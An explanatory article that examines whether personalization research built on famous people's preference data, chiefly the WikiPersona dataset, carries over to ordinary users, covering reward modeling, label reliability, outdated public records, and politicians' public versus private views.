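# Does preference data from public figures generalize to ordinary users?

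## What is personalization, and why use public figures to test it?

Personalizing a language model means adapting its answers to one user's preferences instead of to an average over many people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes personalization as a standard feature of AI services that hundreds of millions of people use. Deployed assistants typically do it by adding notes about the user to the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation starts. Researchers are also developing methods that learn a person's tastes from their past choices, and to test these methods they need people whose tastes they already know. Some have used famous people, which leaves open whether a model that fits a famous person would also fit an ordinary user.

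A developer might train a model on the known positions of a US senator who has spent a career arguing for lower taxes and a balanced budget. The model learns that people who want lower taxes also want a smaller welfare state, and it does very well on the senator. Then an ordinary user says taxes are too high while getting help with a tax return, and later asks whether the government should pay for more childcare. If the model applies the senator's pattern, it will favor an answer that is unenthusiastic about the program, but this user may want both the tax cut and the childcare. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Converse (1964) used nearly the same example, a tax-cutting legislator and a voter who backs him only for the tax cuts. Converse argued that nobody can predict this voter's view of welfare spending from support for tax cuts alone.

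### From the average user to a particular one

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers move a model toward the kind of answer people favor. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one a given person prefers. Each record in a standard dataset contains the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The personalized version in Kirk and colleagues adds information about the user who made the choice.

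From many such pairs developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The usual recipe, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point makes that 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. The developers then tune the language model toward high-scoring answers. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.)

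That formula uses a single $r$ for all users. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that most training pipelines still work this way. Suppose half of all users rate answer A two points above answer B, and the other half rate B two points above A. Each user would pick their preferred answer 88% of the time. But A wins half the time in the pooled labels, so the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good, which is correct on average but doesn't help predict what any single user prefers.

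Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the same relation as an expectation, where the "social" preference that current training targets is the mean of the personal ones. They give examples where the mean doesn't please anyone much. When asking about gene editing, one reader wants efficacy figures and a note on off-target effects, while another wants it compared to a smart eraser that fixes mistakes in a recipe. When asking what happens after death, one wants an explanation based on brain activity and another wants one based on scripture.

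The natural repair is to give each person a reward function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does this by writing $r_i$ for each type of person $i$ and keeping the rest of Bradley-Terry as it was. A working system never sees $r_i$, however. It sees some information $p$ about the person, and has to choose the answer that scores best in the light of it:

$$y^{*}(x,p) = \arg\max_{y}\; r(x, y \mid p)$$

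Here $p$ can be earlier conversations, demographic facts, a paragraph describing the person's tastes, or a few of that person's own preference pairs. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset of preference pairs for fifty famous people, defines the corresponding training objective as making the preferred answer $y_w$ as likely as possible given both $x$ and $p$. A model may still use $p$ poorly. Wang and colleagues found that reward models given a user's past comparisons as context fail to capture the preferences those comparisons convey.

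For most users $p$ is also short. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) expect each user to give so little feedback that a system will probably have to use data from other, similar users. One of the models in Kirk and colleagues does this by representing each user as a learned vector, which is a weighted mix of components that all users share. A user it has not seen before gets a generic vector. The choice of training users matters a good deal in a system like this, because the components describe how those users differ from one another. If it is trained on senators, the components will describe how senators differ rather than how ordinary people do, and a new user who has said one thing about taxes will be matched to the nearest mix of senators' preferences.

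### The appeal of famous people

Real users are the obvious test subjects, and a few datasets include them. For PRISM, the 2024 dataset that Kirk and colleagues build on, 1,500 people in 75 countries described themselves in a survey, wrote their own prompts and rated answers from several models. *EpiPersona* (2026) names it as one of the few public datasets with repeated choices by identified individuals, and calls collecting such data "exceedingly difficult". Researchers have to find people, pay them and get their consent to link records, then find the same people again if they want more data later. Two years on, Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 of the 1,500, at £12 an hour for a session of about 52 minutes. Zollo and colleagues consider human annotation ideal but often impractical to keep up while a method is still changing from week to week.

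Zollo and colleagues invent users instead. They take ten existing reward models and give each artificial user a random set of weights, so that the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. This can produce a whole user base at little cost. But an invented user has no preferences outside the simulation, so there is nothing to check a label against. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble people.

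Public figures look like a compromise between ordinary users and made-up personas (a persona is the representation of a person, real or invented, that a model is asked to fit). Public figures are real people, and Tang and colleagues argue that their preferences are easier to verify than those of a made-up persona. If a dataset shows a well-known vegan choosing the lentil recipe over the steak, a reader can look up what that person has said about food. This material is already public, so researchers don't need access to anyone's private chats or shopping history.

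The largest saving is probably in labeling. A language model trained on thousands of pages about a celebrity can pick the answer that celebrity would prefer, and Tang and colleagues wanted people famous enough for this to work. The model has no such material about an ordinary user, such as a particular nurse in Leeds. Automated judges are weak even when they only have to predict how human annotators rate a personalized answer. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that trained reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation), and that the stronger language-model judges did about as well. It recommends that, ideally, users do the judging themselves.

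All these savings are possible only because the people studied are famous. Tang and colleagues assume their findings will generalize to people who are not, but acknowledge that the questions and preferences in their data could be specific to public figures.

### Four places where the transfer could fail

"Does it generalize?" is too coarse a question to answer from evidence. It helps to break it into four, each of which has its own literature:

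1. Is the public record a true label? A senator's speeches show what the senator says in public, and the senator might choose a different answer in private.
2. Do opinions hang together in the same way among public figures as among ordinary users?
3. Are the two groups' opinions equally stable?
4. Do their average positions match?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Even if every label about the senator were correct, and senators and voters agreed on average about everything, the model in the opening example would still misjudge the user with the tax return, because its mistake was to infer one opinion from another.

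Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts that person's other opinions. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension program, probably also opposes nationalizing industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes. Constraint is a matter of degree, and little of it comes from logic. Wanting higher public spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance all at once is contradictory, but someone can consistently want lower taxes and more childcare money if they accept a larger deficit. Low constraint is therefore not a sign of confusion, but it makes a person's opinions hard to predict from a single remark.

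The standard measure of stability is the retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's answers to the same question on two occasions. If a panel rates its support for a carbon tax in January and again in February, the retest correlation is close to 1 when the strongest supporters in January are also the strongest in February, and close to 0 when the January answers don't help predict the February ones. Stability matters for preference pairs because a label is poor training data if the person who gave it would reverse it a month later.

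*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) defines an idiosyncratic preference as a stable opinion that can't be predicted from the person's other opinions. For example, a voter who is conservative on nearly everything might want marijuana legalized and give the same answer two months later. Asking twice is essential because in a single survey this voter looks the same as someone who ticked a box at random, since both depart from the expected pattern.

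A personalization system should distinguish idiosyncratic preferences from random answers, which are noise it should ignore. An idiosyncratic preference is something the user really wants, but by definition a system cannot infer it from the user's other views and how views usually go together in other people, so the user has to reveal it. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book based on British surveys that returned to the same respondents, argues that such opinions are widespread and significantly shape people's political choices.

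An opinion gap is a difference in average position between public figures or elites and the mass public, meaning the whole adult population as measured by a representative survey. If there is a gap, a model that starts from the typical public figure's position will start in the wrong place for the typical user. A few answers from the user could correct the starting point, so this may be the easiest of the four problems to fix.

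### Political elites and other public figures

A public figure is anyone whose views and habits are widely documented. A political elite is a person with a political role, such as a legislator, a candidate or a party delegate. The groups overlap only partly, since most party delegates are unknown outside their districts and most celebrities have never run for office. Of the fifty people in Tang and colleagues' dataset, seven have held elected office, among them Bernie Sanders and Barack Obama. The others include athletes, actors, musicians, AI professors and the chef Gordon Ramsay.

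Among public figures, political scientists have mostly studied elites. In *Studying Elite vs Mass Opinion*, Hoffmann-Lange (2008) gives the customary definition of elites as people in leadership positions in powerful political institutions or private organizations who can influence important decisions. The dataset includes both Jeff Bezos, who would fit this definition, and Halle Berry, who would not. Hoffmann-Lange also reports that few surveys have questioned both elites and the public, and that most of those compared members of parliament with voters.

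Newer work covers a wider range of elites but not celebrities. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) uses seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 13,687 members of the American public and 4,852 foreign policy elites from Congress, executive agencies, universities, think tanks, the media, interest groups and NGOs. Lauderdale and colleagues use state legislators for their elite comparison. All of this research concerns opinions on policy, but an assistant also has to get recipes and travel plans right.

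It is hard to say how far results about legislators apply to a tennis champion. Converse expected political elites to hold fewer contradictory opinions, partly because they think about politics much more often than the public does. A senator may have to take positions on taxes, welfare and trade in the same week, in front of opponents who will point out any inconsistency. A tennis champion doesn't face that pressure in her career, so her political opinions could be as loosely connected as anyone else's. That would make her a better stand-in for ordinary users than the senator, but her opinions are difficult to find out. Tang and colleagues, for example, could not infer Serena Williams's political affiliation for lack of public information.

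## How is a preference dataset built from famous people, and what did it show?

Tang and colleagues spent about $500 in OpenAI fees and eleven days of GPU time building WikiPersona, a dataset of roughly 10,000 preference pairs, 200 for each of fifty famous people. By comparison, Kirk and colleagues must have paid their returning PRISM participants around £5,500 in total. WikiPersona was cheap because language models did nearly all the work. GPT-4 picked most of the people, wrote their questions and labeled their preferences, while Zephyr-7B, a much smaller open model, wrote the answers.

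The results below are from the paper's first version (May 2025). Tang and colleagues later retitled it *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?*, removing the mention of famous people from the title.

### From a name to a preference pair

Tang and colleagues wanted people whose preferences clash, so they used GPT-4 to help draw up eleven "axes" on which people differ, including politics, diet, religion, age, education and AI professors. For each axis, they asked GPT-4 for up to five categories and a famous person to represent each one. For politics, it returned Bernie Sanders (liberal), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (progressive), Joe Biden (centrist), Donald Trump (conservative) and Rand Paul (libertarian). For diet, it returned Ellen DeGeneres (vegan), Gwyneth Paltrow (gluten-free), Megan Fox (paleo), Jennifer Aniston (Mediterranean) and Halle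 Berry (ketogenic, or very low-carbohydrate and high-fat).

GPT-4 then wrote two sets of questions. "Personal" questions are ones a particular person might ask an AI assistant day to day. One of Biden's asks for a summary of the latest UN climate report and its implications for US policy. "Divergent" questions are shared by everyone on an axis. GPT-4 was given the names and categories of those people and wrote questions they might all ask while hoping for different answers. One for the diet group asks for famous global cuisines with healthier alternatives. Each person has 100 questions of each kind, split evenly between training and testing, which gives 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs per person.

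The third step was to get answers that differ in substance. When Tang and colleagues sampled Zephyr several times, the answers had much the same content, so they prompted it to name an axis relevant to the question, list the kinds of user along that axis, pick one kind and answer for that user. They collected fifty answers per question and deleted phrases that revealed the intended user, such as "For our liberal audience". They then scored the answers with a general-purpose reward model and kept twenty with nearly equal scores, so that no answer would be preferred just for being better written. Finally, they grouped those twenty by meaning into four clusters and took one answer from each.

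Finally, GPT-4 had to simulate the named person and choose between answers two at a time, in a small knockout tournament. For Berry and the global cuisines, the preferred answer recommends Southeast Asian dishes with coconut, avocado and nuts, and the rejected one lists vegan dishes. GPT-4 explained its choice by Berry's ketogenic diet. (Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 78% of a small sample of labels.)

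Everyone on an axis shares the same divergent questions and the same four answers, so the answer preferred for Berry can be rejected for DeGeneres. A model cannot do well on these questions without accounting for who is asking, which makes them a good test of personalization.

### People chosen as examples of a type

Berry is in the dataset because she eats a ketogenic diet, and that category shaped every later step. Her divergent questions are about food, Zephyr wrote candidate answers for vegans, paleo eaters and the other diet categories, and GPT-4 chose the ketogenic answer because that is Berry's category. Someone who eats a bit of everything but has cut down on bread would have been a poor example of any diet category, so GPT-4 would have had no reason to pick them, however famous they were.

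The same design limits which preferences the dataset can record. Each divergent answer addresses one category, and only four answers are kept. Most axes have five categories, and on those axes at least one of the five celebrities has no answer written for their type. GPT-4 must still choose, under instructions to take the least bad answer or to pick at random if two are equal.

Tang and colleagues also required that the answers be written without information about the user, since a company would have none about a new customer. They met this requirement in a narrow sense, because the prompt to Zephyr doesn't identify Berry as the user. But for divergent questions, the prompt includes the list of types that Berry and the others represent. A company wouldn't know in advance that a new customer follows one of five diets.

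Personal questions are less restricted. Zephyr can choose any axis when answering them, and GPT-4's instructions allow questions unrelated to what the person is famous for. But the instructions also call for questions on which the person would prefer a different response from the general public. The data are therefore less likely to include cases where a celebrity wants the same thing as everyone else, such as a clear explanation of how to reset a router.

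The categories describe some people better than others, even among these fifty. Tang and colleagues checked ten questions for each of ten people, rating whether the person might really ask them, from 1 (definitely) to 3 (not likely). Personal questions averaged 1.18 and divergent ones 1.52, but the divergent scores varied with the category. Sanders, Trump and Berry, who represent an ideology or a diet, each scored 1.2. Bill Clinton, who represents people with a graduate degree, and Barack Obama, who represents adults, men and married fathers, each scored 2.0. Beyoncé, who represents the southern United States, scored 2.2.

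This evidence is thin, since there were only five divergent questions per person and the researchers were the raters, but it fits the labels. The five people on the religion axis agreed least about which answer was best, and those on the family and gender axes agreed most. On family questions, an average of two people chose each winning answer, compared with about 1.25 if their choices had been evenly spread. Knowing that someone is a committed vegan seems to reveal more about what they want from an assistant than knowing that they are divorced. This matters for transfer to ordinary users because everyone has an age, a home region and a marital status, but only some people have a named diet or a consistent ideology.

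Choosing famous people skews the sample. The median age of the fifty people is 57, and all of them are wealthy or moderately wealthy. Most live in the United States, and on eight of the eleven axes most are white. The diet axis is one of the most lopsided, with five women who all live in California, most of them actresses. Tang and colleagues did not intend this and suspect that GPT-4's training data included many articles about Hollywood fad diets. They saw no visible bias when they compared accuracy across demographic groups, but the comparison included no poor people, so the dataset has no evidence about the food preferences of, for example, a vegan on a tight budget.

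### Prompts, personal models and a shared model

Tang and colleagues compared three ways of fitting a model to these people. Prompting leaves Zephyr unchanged and puts information about the user before the question. Personal models give each person a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) trained only on that person's pairs. The shared model has a single adapter trained on many people's pairs together, and a prefix (text placed before the question) indicates whose preferences apply.

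Both kinds of training use direct preference optimization. For the shared model, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,p)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the model gave it before training, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again. An answer's score is now the amount by which training has raised its probability, and the loss falls as the preferred answer $y_w$ pulls ahead of the rejected answer $y_l$. In a personal model the prefix $p$ drops out, because the adapter only ever sees one person.

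The prefixes differ in how much they reveal:

- a meaningless tag, such as "special person tag 3"
- two of the person's questions with the answers they preferred
- a two-paragraph description of the person, which Zephyr or GPT-4 infers from a few such examples without seeing the name
- the person's name
- a description that GPT-4 writes from the name

Tang and colleagues treat the last two as upper bounds, since a name doesn't help if the model has never read about the person. They also tried replacing the text with a learned vector. This worked surprisingly well on personal questions but poorly on divergent ones, perhaps because such vectors are similar for "I like lamps" and "I don't like lamps".

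The model gets a test pair right if it gives the preferred answer a higher average probability per token (a word or part of a word) than the rejected one. Random guessing scores 50%.

### What carried over from one celebrity to another

Prompting hardly helped. With two examples in the prompt, Zephyr scored 49% on personal questions and 50% on divergent ones, and three other models did no better. Choosing examples similar to the question, instead of using fixed ones, made little difference. All four models had between one and eight billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger models people use in 2026.

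Personal models did far better on the people they were trained on, especially on divergent questions. The amount of data they needed varied. Berry's model beat the untrained baseline with fewer than 20 pairs, while Trump's needed 60.

Tang and colleagues then tested each personal model on the other people in a group of ten from the politics and diet axes. The models still showed some improvement on personal questions, which suggests that part of what they had learned was common to everyone, but they showed none on divergent questions. A model trained only on Sanders learns to favor liberal answers and keeps favoring them when the user is Trump. Giving the model a good description of the new user didn't help, because it had never learned to use one.

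The shared model could in principle learn to use descriptions of people who were not in its training data. To test this, Tang and colleagues split the fifty people into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. On people left out of training, the shared model scored 54% with no prefix, 59% with two examples, 60% with the description Zephyr inferred and 65% with the description written from the name. It scored at most one point higher on people in the training set, so leaving someone out of training made almost no difference for celebrities drawn from the same axes.

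A harder version leaves out a whole axis, so that the model meets, for example, the diet group without having trained on any of its people. Accuracy on the unseen people, averaged over the eleven axes, was as follows:

| Information about the user | Personal questions | Divergent questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 52% |
| Meaningless tag | 56% | 53% |
| Two examples | 60% | 60% |
| Description inferred by Zephyr | 60% | 60% |
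| Description inferred by GPT-4 | 61% | 64% |
| Name | 61% | 64% |
| Description written from the name | 63% | 67% |

Better descriptions help, but mainly on divergent questions. On personal questions, GPT-4's description is only one point better than two raw examples. Tang and colleagues also tested the shared model with descriptions of the wrong person. This hurt performance a lot on divergent questions, as expected if the model uses the description. On personal questions, the wrong description did not do much worse than the right one, and in general a wrong description was better than none. So some of the six-point gain on personal questions can't come from knowing the user. Tang and colleagues suspect that people's preferences overlap, and that the model also learned something from the standard wording around each description.

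This is a problem for applying the results to ordinary users. The evidence that the model is fitting the individual is weakest on personal questions, which are closer to what people ask an assistant in daily life. It is strongest on divergent questions, where Zephyr wrote the answers for a known list of types and the model may only need to identify the type.

The descriptions suggest this is how it works. Tang and colleagues measured how many words each inferred description shared with the one written from the person's name. On a scale from 0 to 1, Zephyr's descriptions scored 0.23 against the correct person's description and 0.22 against a random other person's. GPT-4's scored 0.29 and 0.26, respectively. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, and a description can be useful if it gets one important thing right.

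For Ocasio-Cortez, GPT-4 correctly inferred the main thing, that the user leaned progressive, from a few questions on subjects such as the national debt and the Green New Deal, a package of climate and economic policies. It also predicted that this user would value equitable solutions to social problems and might not welcome neutral answers. Guessing many opinions from a few works if the user's opinions have high constraint. It would go wrong with the user from the opening example, who complains about taxes and also wants more money for childcare.

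GPT-4 missed some details even about celebrities. It inferred that the actor Ian McKellen belonged to the "elderly community", but not that he is an activist in the queer community. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the examples, which probably didn't cover the subject.

They also looked at each axis separately, using GPT-4's descriptions, and found two significant drops. When they left politics out of training, accuracy on the politicians' personal questions was 54%, against 61% for the people the model had trained on. The 54% is about what the shared model scores with no information about the user. Tang and colleagues point out that politicians are known almost entirely for their politics, so even their personal questions tend to be political. When they left out the family axis, accuracy on its divergent questions was 62%, against 67%.

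The politics result is more convincing than the family result (p = 0.003 versus 0.028). Tang and colleagues made 22 such comparisons, so about one would come out significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Each axis has only four or five people, so they are too generous in reading the lack of significant drops elsewhere as a sign of strong generalization. On the education axis, even a nine-point drop in accuracy on divergent questions was not significant. Divergent accuracy was lower on eight of the eleven axes when the model had not trained on them.

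In a last test, the models wrote answers and GPT-4 judged which ones each celebrity would prefer. The shared model with GPT-4's description beat plain Zephyr 64% of the time, and beat the same model without the description 68% of the time. Plain Zephyr did worse with a description than without one. These results confirm that training taught the shared model to use descriptions. But GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, so the test is not an independent check on whether the celebrities would be pleased.

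### From famous people to everyone else

Tang and colleagues expect these findings to hold for ordinary people because the inferred descriptions never use the person's name. A method that works from a few choices alone should work for anyone who has made a few choices.

Leaving out the name stops the model from simply recalling a celebrity's views, but only when it infers the description. GPT-4 knew the name when it wrote the questions and when it labeled the answers. The examples it later sees without the name are therefore the choices of someone picked as a clear case, often between answers written for clear cases. It is probably much easier to recognize a ketogenic dieter from four such choices than to learn anything useful from four choices by someone with ordinary, mixed eating habits.

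Tang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that the questions and preferences may be specific to famous people, and they say that their personas are not faithful copies of the real individuals. As a next step, they suggest getting questions or labels from those individuals, which would fix wrong labels but would not make the fifty people more typical. Every accuracy figure in the paper comes from training and testing on celebrities.

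The ranking of methods, like their accuracy, may not transfer to ordinary users. Developers mostly want to know whether to give a model raw examples or a description, and GPT-4's descriptions worked better in WikiPersona. But a short description works best when a person is easy to summarize. If someone's opinions don't follow a familiar pattern, a two-paragraph description may leave out what the raw examples would have shown. The near tie on personal questions suggests that the advantage of descriptions could be small for such users.

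### Other tests that use real people

Most alternatives to WikiPersona lack either real people or a public record of them. *PERSONA*, by Castricato, Lile and colleagues, generates 1,586 invented people from US census data, which avoids a sample made up of the rich and famous. Role-play benchmarks can look similar to WikiPersona, but they test whether a model can talk like a character. A model could be good at imitating Sanders but bad at answering his question in a way he would like, or the reverse.

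A 2026 test, *user awareness in frontier models*, names real people as the user in the system prompt, giving each person's name, affiliation and email address. It uses four groups of 70 identities, chosen to separate the effect of a recognizable name from that of an affiliation. One group consists of famous people in AI, mostly safety and alignment experts, and another of ordinary people who work in AI.

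WikiPersona has no comparison group of unknown people, so its results cannot be used to distinguish patterns that hold for people in general from those that hold only for celebrities. Spending another $500 on GPT-4 would not be enough to add this group, because unknown people would have to label their own preferences.

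## Does a public record reveal what a person prefers?

GPT-4 chose a recipe for Halle Berry from what it had read about her diet, without anyone asking her which she wanted. Her label is therefore an inference from a public record, two steps away from her actual preference. Suppose a senator privately thinks the government should pay for more childcare but votes against it because the party opposes it. An assistant should serve the private preference, but the public record contains only the vote. An outsider who labels the senator's preferences from that record will guess that the senator dislikes childcare spending, which follows from the record but is wrong. An outsider can also misread an accurate record, or rely on a part of it that is years old.

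### What the label check measured

The 78% agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators is based on only 100 human judgments of 50 preference pairs. Tang and colleagues recruited nine friends, aged 22 to 35, to predict the choices of Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Halle Berry and Ellen DeGeneres. Two annotators answered the same ten questions about each famous person, and one annotator covered two people. Annotators first took a two-question quiz about their person, and anyone who got an answer wrong had to read at least that person's Wikipedia page. Agreement with GPT-4 ranged from 70% for Biden and DeGeneres to 95% for Trump.

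Two people who picked answers by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.51 between the annotators and GPT-4, and 0.49 between the two annotators for each person. For Biden, kappa between the two annotators was only 0.17. Tang and colleagues suggest that the task was ambiguous and that some annotators lacked background knowledge. Many annotators also reported feeling lost when comparing long answers.

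None of these figures gives the accuracy of the labels, because none of the five famous people took part. With two answers to choose from, exactly one of GPT-4 and the annotator is right whenever they disagree. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If $b$ is the share of judgments on which both are right, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = b + \frac{0.22}{2}, \qquad 0 \le b \le 0.78$$

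GPT-4 and the annotators agreed 78% of the time, so their average accuracy can be at most 89%, and it could be much lower. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each would be right about 87% of the time. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since both rely on the same public coverage.

The instructions probably made shared mistakes more likely. Tang and colleagues told annotators to assume that people like answers supporting the views they advocate, and not to consider whether someone might want to understand the other side. A senator preparing for a debate might want to. The instructions also used the same two worked examples as GPT-4's prompt. In one, someone asks how to stay safe from COVID-19, and the suggested choice for Trump is an answer about sunlight and bleach instead of one about vaccination, because he had mentioned such treatments at a White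 House briefing. That remark is weak evidence of what someone wants to hear when asking for health advice.

### Guesses compared with people's own answers

A better test compares the guess with what the person chose. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models the profiles of real people and asked which of two answers each person had preferred. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time on PRISM and 64% on OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions. It reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but in that set one option openly reflected something in the profile. They also had crowd workers guess on 300 of the OpinionQA cases, with three workers voting on each. The workers were right 63% of the time and GPT-4 62%.

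Tang and colleagues cite this research to support their labels. They reason that if GPT-4 can match a human outsider when judging an ordinary person, it should do at least as well with a celebrity who appears often in its training data. That is plausible, because a celebrity's record contains far more than a survey profile. But the human outsiders were wrong more than a third of the time, so matching them is a low standard.

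Dong and colleagues got better results by having GPT-4 rate its certainty out of 100. On OpinionQA, it was right in 80% of the cases it rated 80 or higher, but these were only 480 of about 3,000 cases. Keeping only the confident labels would probably skew a dataset toward people whose opinions follow from their profiles.

A person's past choices help somewhat in predicting new ones. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict the choices of 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either of two answers or neither. In the best setup, the model saw eight of the annotator's earlier judgments and the annotator's spoken reasons for them. It correctly predicted 58% of choices about which answer was less harmful and 56% of choices about which was more helpful, compared with 33% for random guessing. Averaged over all setups, the predictions were not significantly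 better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent choice. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the model predicted the annotator's choice correctly only about 36% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

Newer benchmarks report much higher agreement, but again among judges other than the users themselves. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model judge and human annotators favored the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs when both used a written list of what the user wanted. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students judged answers with access to the user's profile, and their majority agreed with the model judge 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Because the judges in each study read the same description of the user, their high agreement is unsurprising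 and doesn't show whether the description is accurate.

Adding more model judges may not help either. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* found that language models agreed strongly with one another about which facts about a user were relevant to a question, but marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than human annotators did.

### Records that go out of date

WikiPersona lists Ellen DeGeneres as its vegan. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this is out of date and say she stopped being vegan after 2020, but she had publicly said she had stopped before then. In *Relatable*, a stand-up special that Netflix Tudum's *Ellen DeGeneres Timeline of her Comedy Career* dates to 2018, she talked about having been vegan for eight years. According to The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, she said she had stopped "for no reason really" and still ate mostly plants, with occasional fish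 and eggs. Romper's *9 Things Fans Learned About Ellen DeGeneres From 'Relatable'* also reports the fish and eggs. Tang and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which dates from about five years after the special.

The human check was poorly suited to catching this error. One quiz question asked which diet described DeGeneres "at least at one point in her life", and the correct answer was vegan. An annotator who knew that she had eaten fish and eggs, and labeled accordingly, would have been correct but would have lowered the agreement rate.

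The old label will still often give the right answer, since DeGeneres would presumably be happy with a lentil stew. The error matters when the choice is between a vegan dish and grilled fish. Her change of diet would also have been hard to infer from other facts about her, because she said she had no particular reason for it.

Tang and colleagues note that, as with DeGeneres, Taylor Swift's category ("single") is out of date. They also note that GPT-4 gave Bill Clinton questions on older topics, perhaps because the press has covered him less since his presidency. Clinton may have changed his mind on some of those topics.

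A model's general knowledge of politics also goes out of date. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-20b, play Spanish citizens and judge social media posts attributed to three party leaders. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas ranked the leaders in the same order as real voters in every monthly poll up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends. From 2025 the match weakened among right-wing voters. The study tested voters' views of politicians rather than politicians' own preferences, but a model labeling those preferences has the same cutoff.

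### Politicians in public and in private

Even an up-to-date record may misrepresent a politician. As a simplification, a public position can be written as a weighted average:

$$\text{public position} = w_1(\text{own view}) + w_2(\text{voters' view}) + w_3(\text{party's view})$$

If $w_3$ is large, members of a party will take similar positions on every issue, and one position will be enough to predict the others. A politician's opinions will then look highly constrained to an outsider, although some of the constraint comes from the party. Staff often draft a politician's statements with the party line in mind, and politicians who contradict themselves can expect criticism. Voters can push a politician toward the party line or away from it. A senator from a farming state might defend subsidies that both the senator and the party would otherwise oppose.

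Votes alone cannot separate these influences. *Disentangling the Role of Ideology and Partisanship in Legislative Voting* (2018), a study of Argentina, points out that the main divide in most legislatures is between government and opposition, so votes reflect ideology and party together. Researchers have therefore started to survey legislators about their own preferences.

*The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* compares US House members' votes with their answers to surveys from the 1996 and 1998 elections. After accounting for those answers, party had an effect in only about 40% of recorded votes. The effect was most common on close votes, procedural votes and the party's key issues, and least common on matters of conscience. Project Vote Smart, which ran the surveys, publishes candidates' answers for voters, so the answers were also public positions. Members'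 votes could differ more from their private views than from their survey answers.

Party discipline may constrain speeches less than votes. *Speeches vs. Votes*, a summary of research on the Swiss legislature, reports that members of the same party disagree more in what they say than in how they vote. This is slightly encouraging for labels that come from a language model, which was probably trained on more speeches and interviews than voting records. But the researchers explain the differences by what constituents wanted on energy policy, so the speeches may reflect voters' views as much as the speakers' own.

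The best evidence would compare sitting legislators' anonymous answers with their votes. *Still the Same?* comes close by surveying former House members, who no longer depend on voters or party leaders. It finds that voting records may be closer to members' real preferences than scholars had thought. Matsusaka (2025) provides similar evidence from 4,192 votes on 33 laws in ten US states. Legislators' own ideology was the main explanation for how they voted, and constituents' opinion was secondary. There was no reliable sign that competitive elections or party pressure brought votes closer to what constituents wanted.

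Senators who secretly disagree with their party on most issues are probably rare. A voting record seems to be a fair guide to a legislator's general ideology, but a weaker one on issues where the party pressures members to vote its way. None of this research covers actors or athletes, who have other reasons to manage their image, such as keeping sponsors.

### Recalling a position and inferring one

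A language model can recall Bernie Sanders's position on health care, but it has to infer an ordinary user's position from whatever that user has told it. Correctly recalling public figures' views is therefore not evidence that a model can infer the views of ordinary users.

Before their experiment, Yeste and colleagues asked their model about each of the three Spanish leaders 20 times to measure its recall. It recognized the leader and named the right party every time. Its placements of each leader on a ten-point left-right scale never varied by more than one point. It never recognized the three control names, which were two invented Spanish names and a code.

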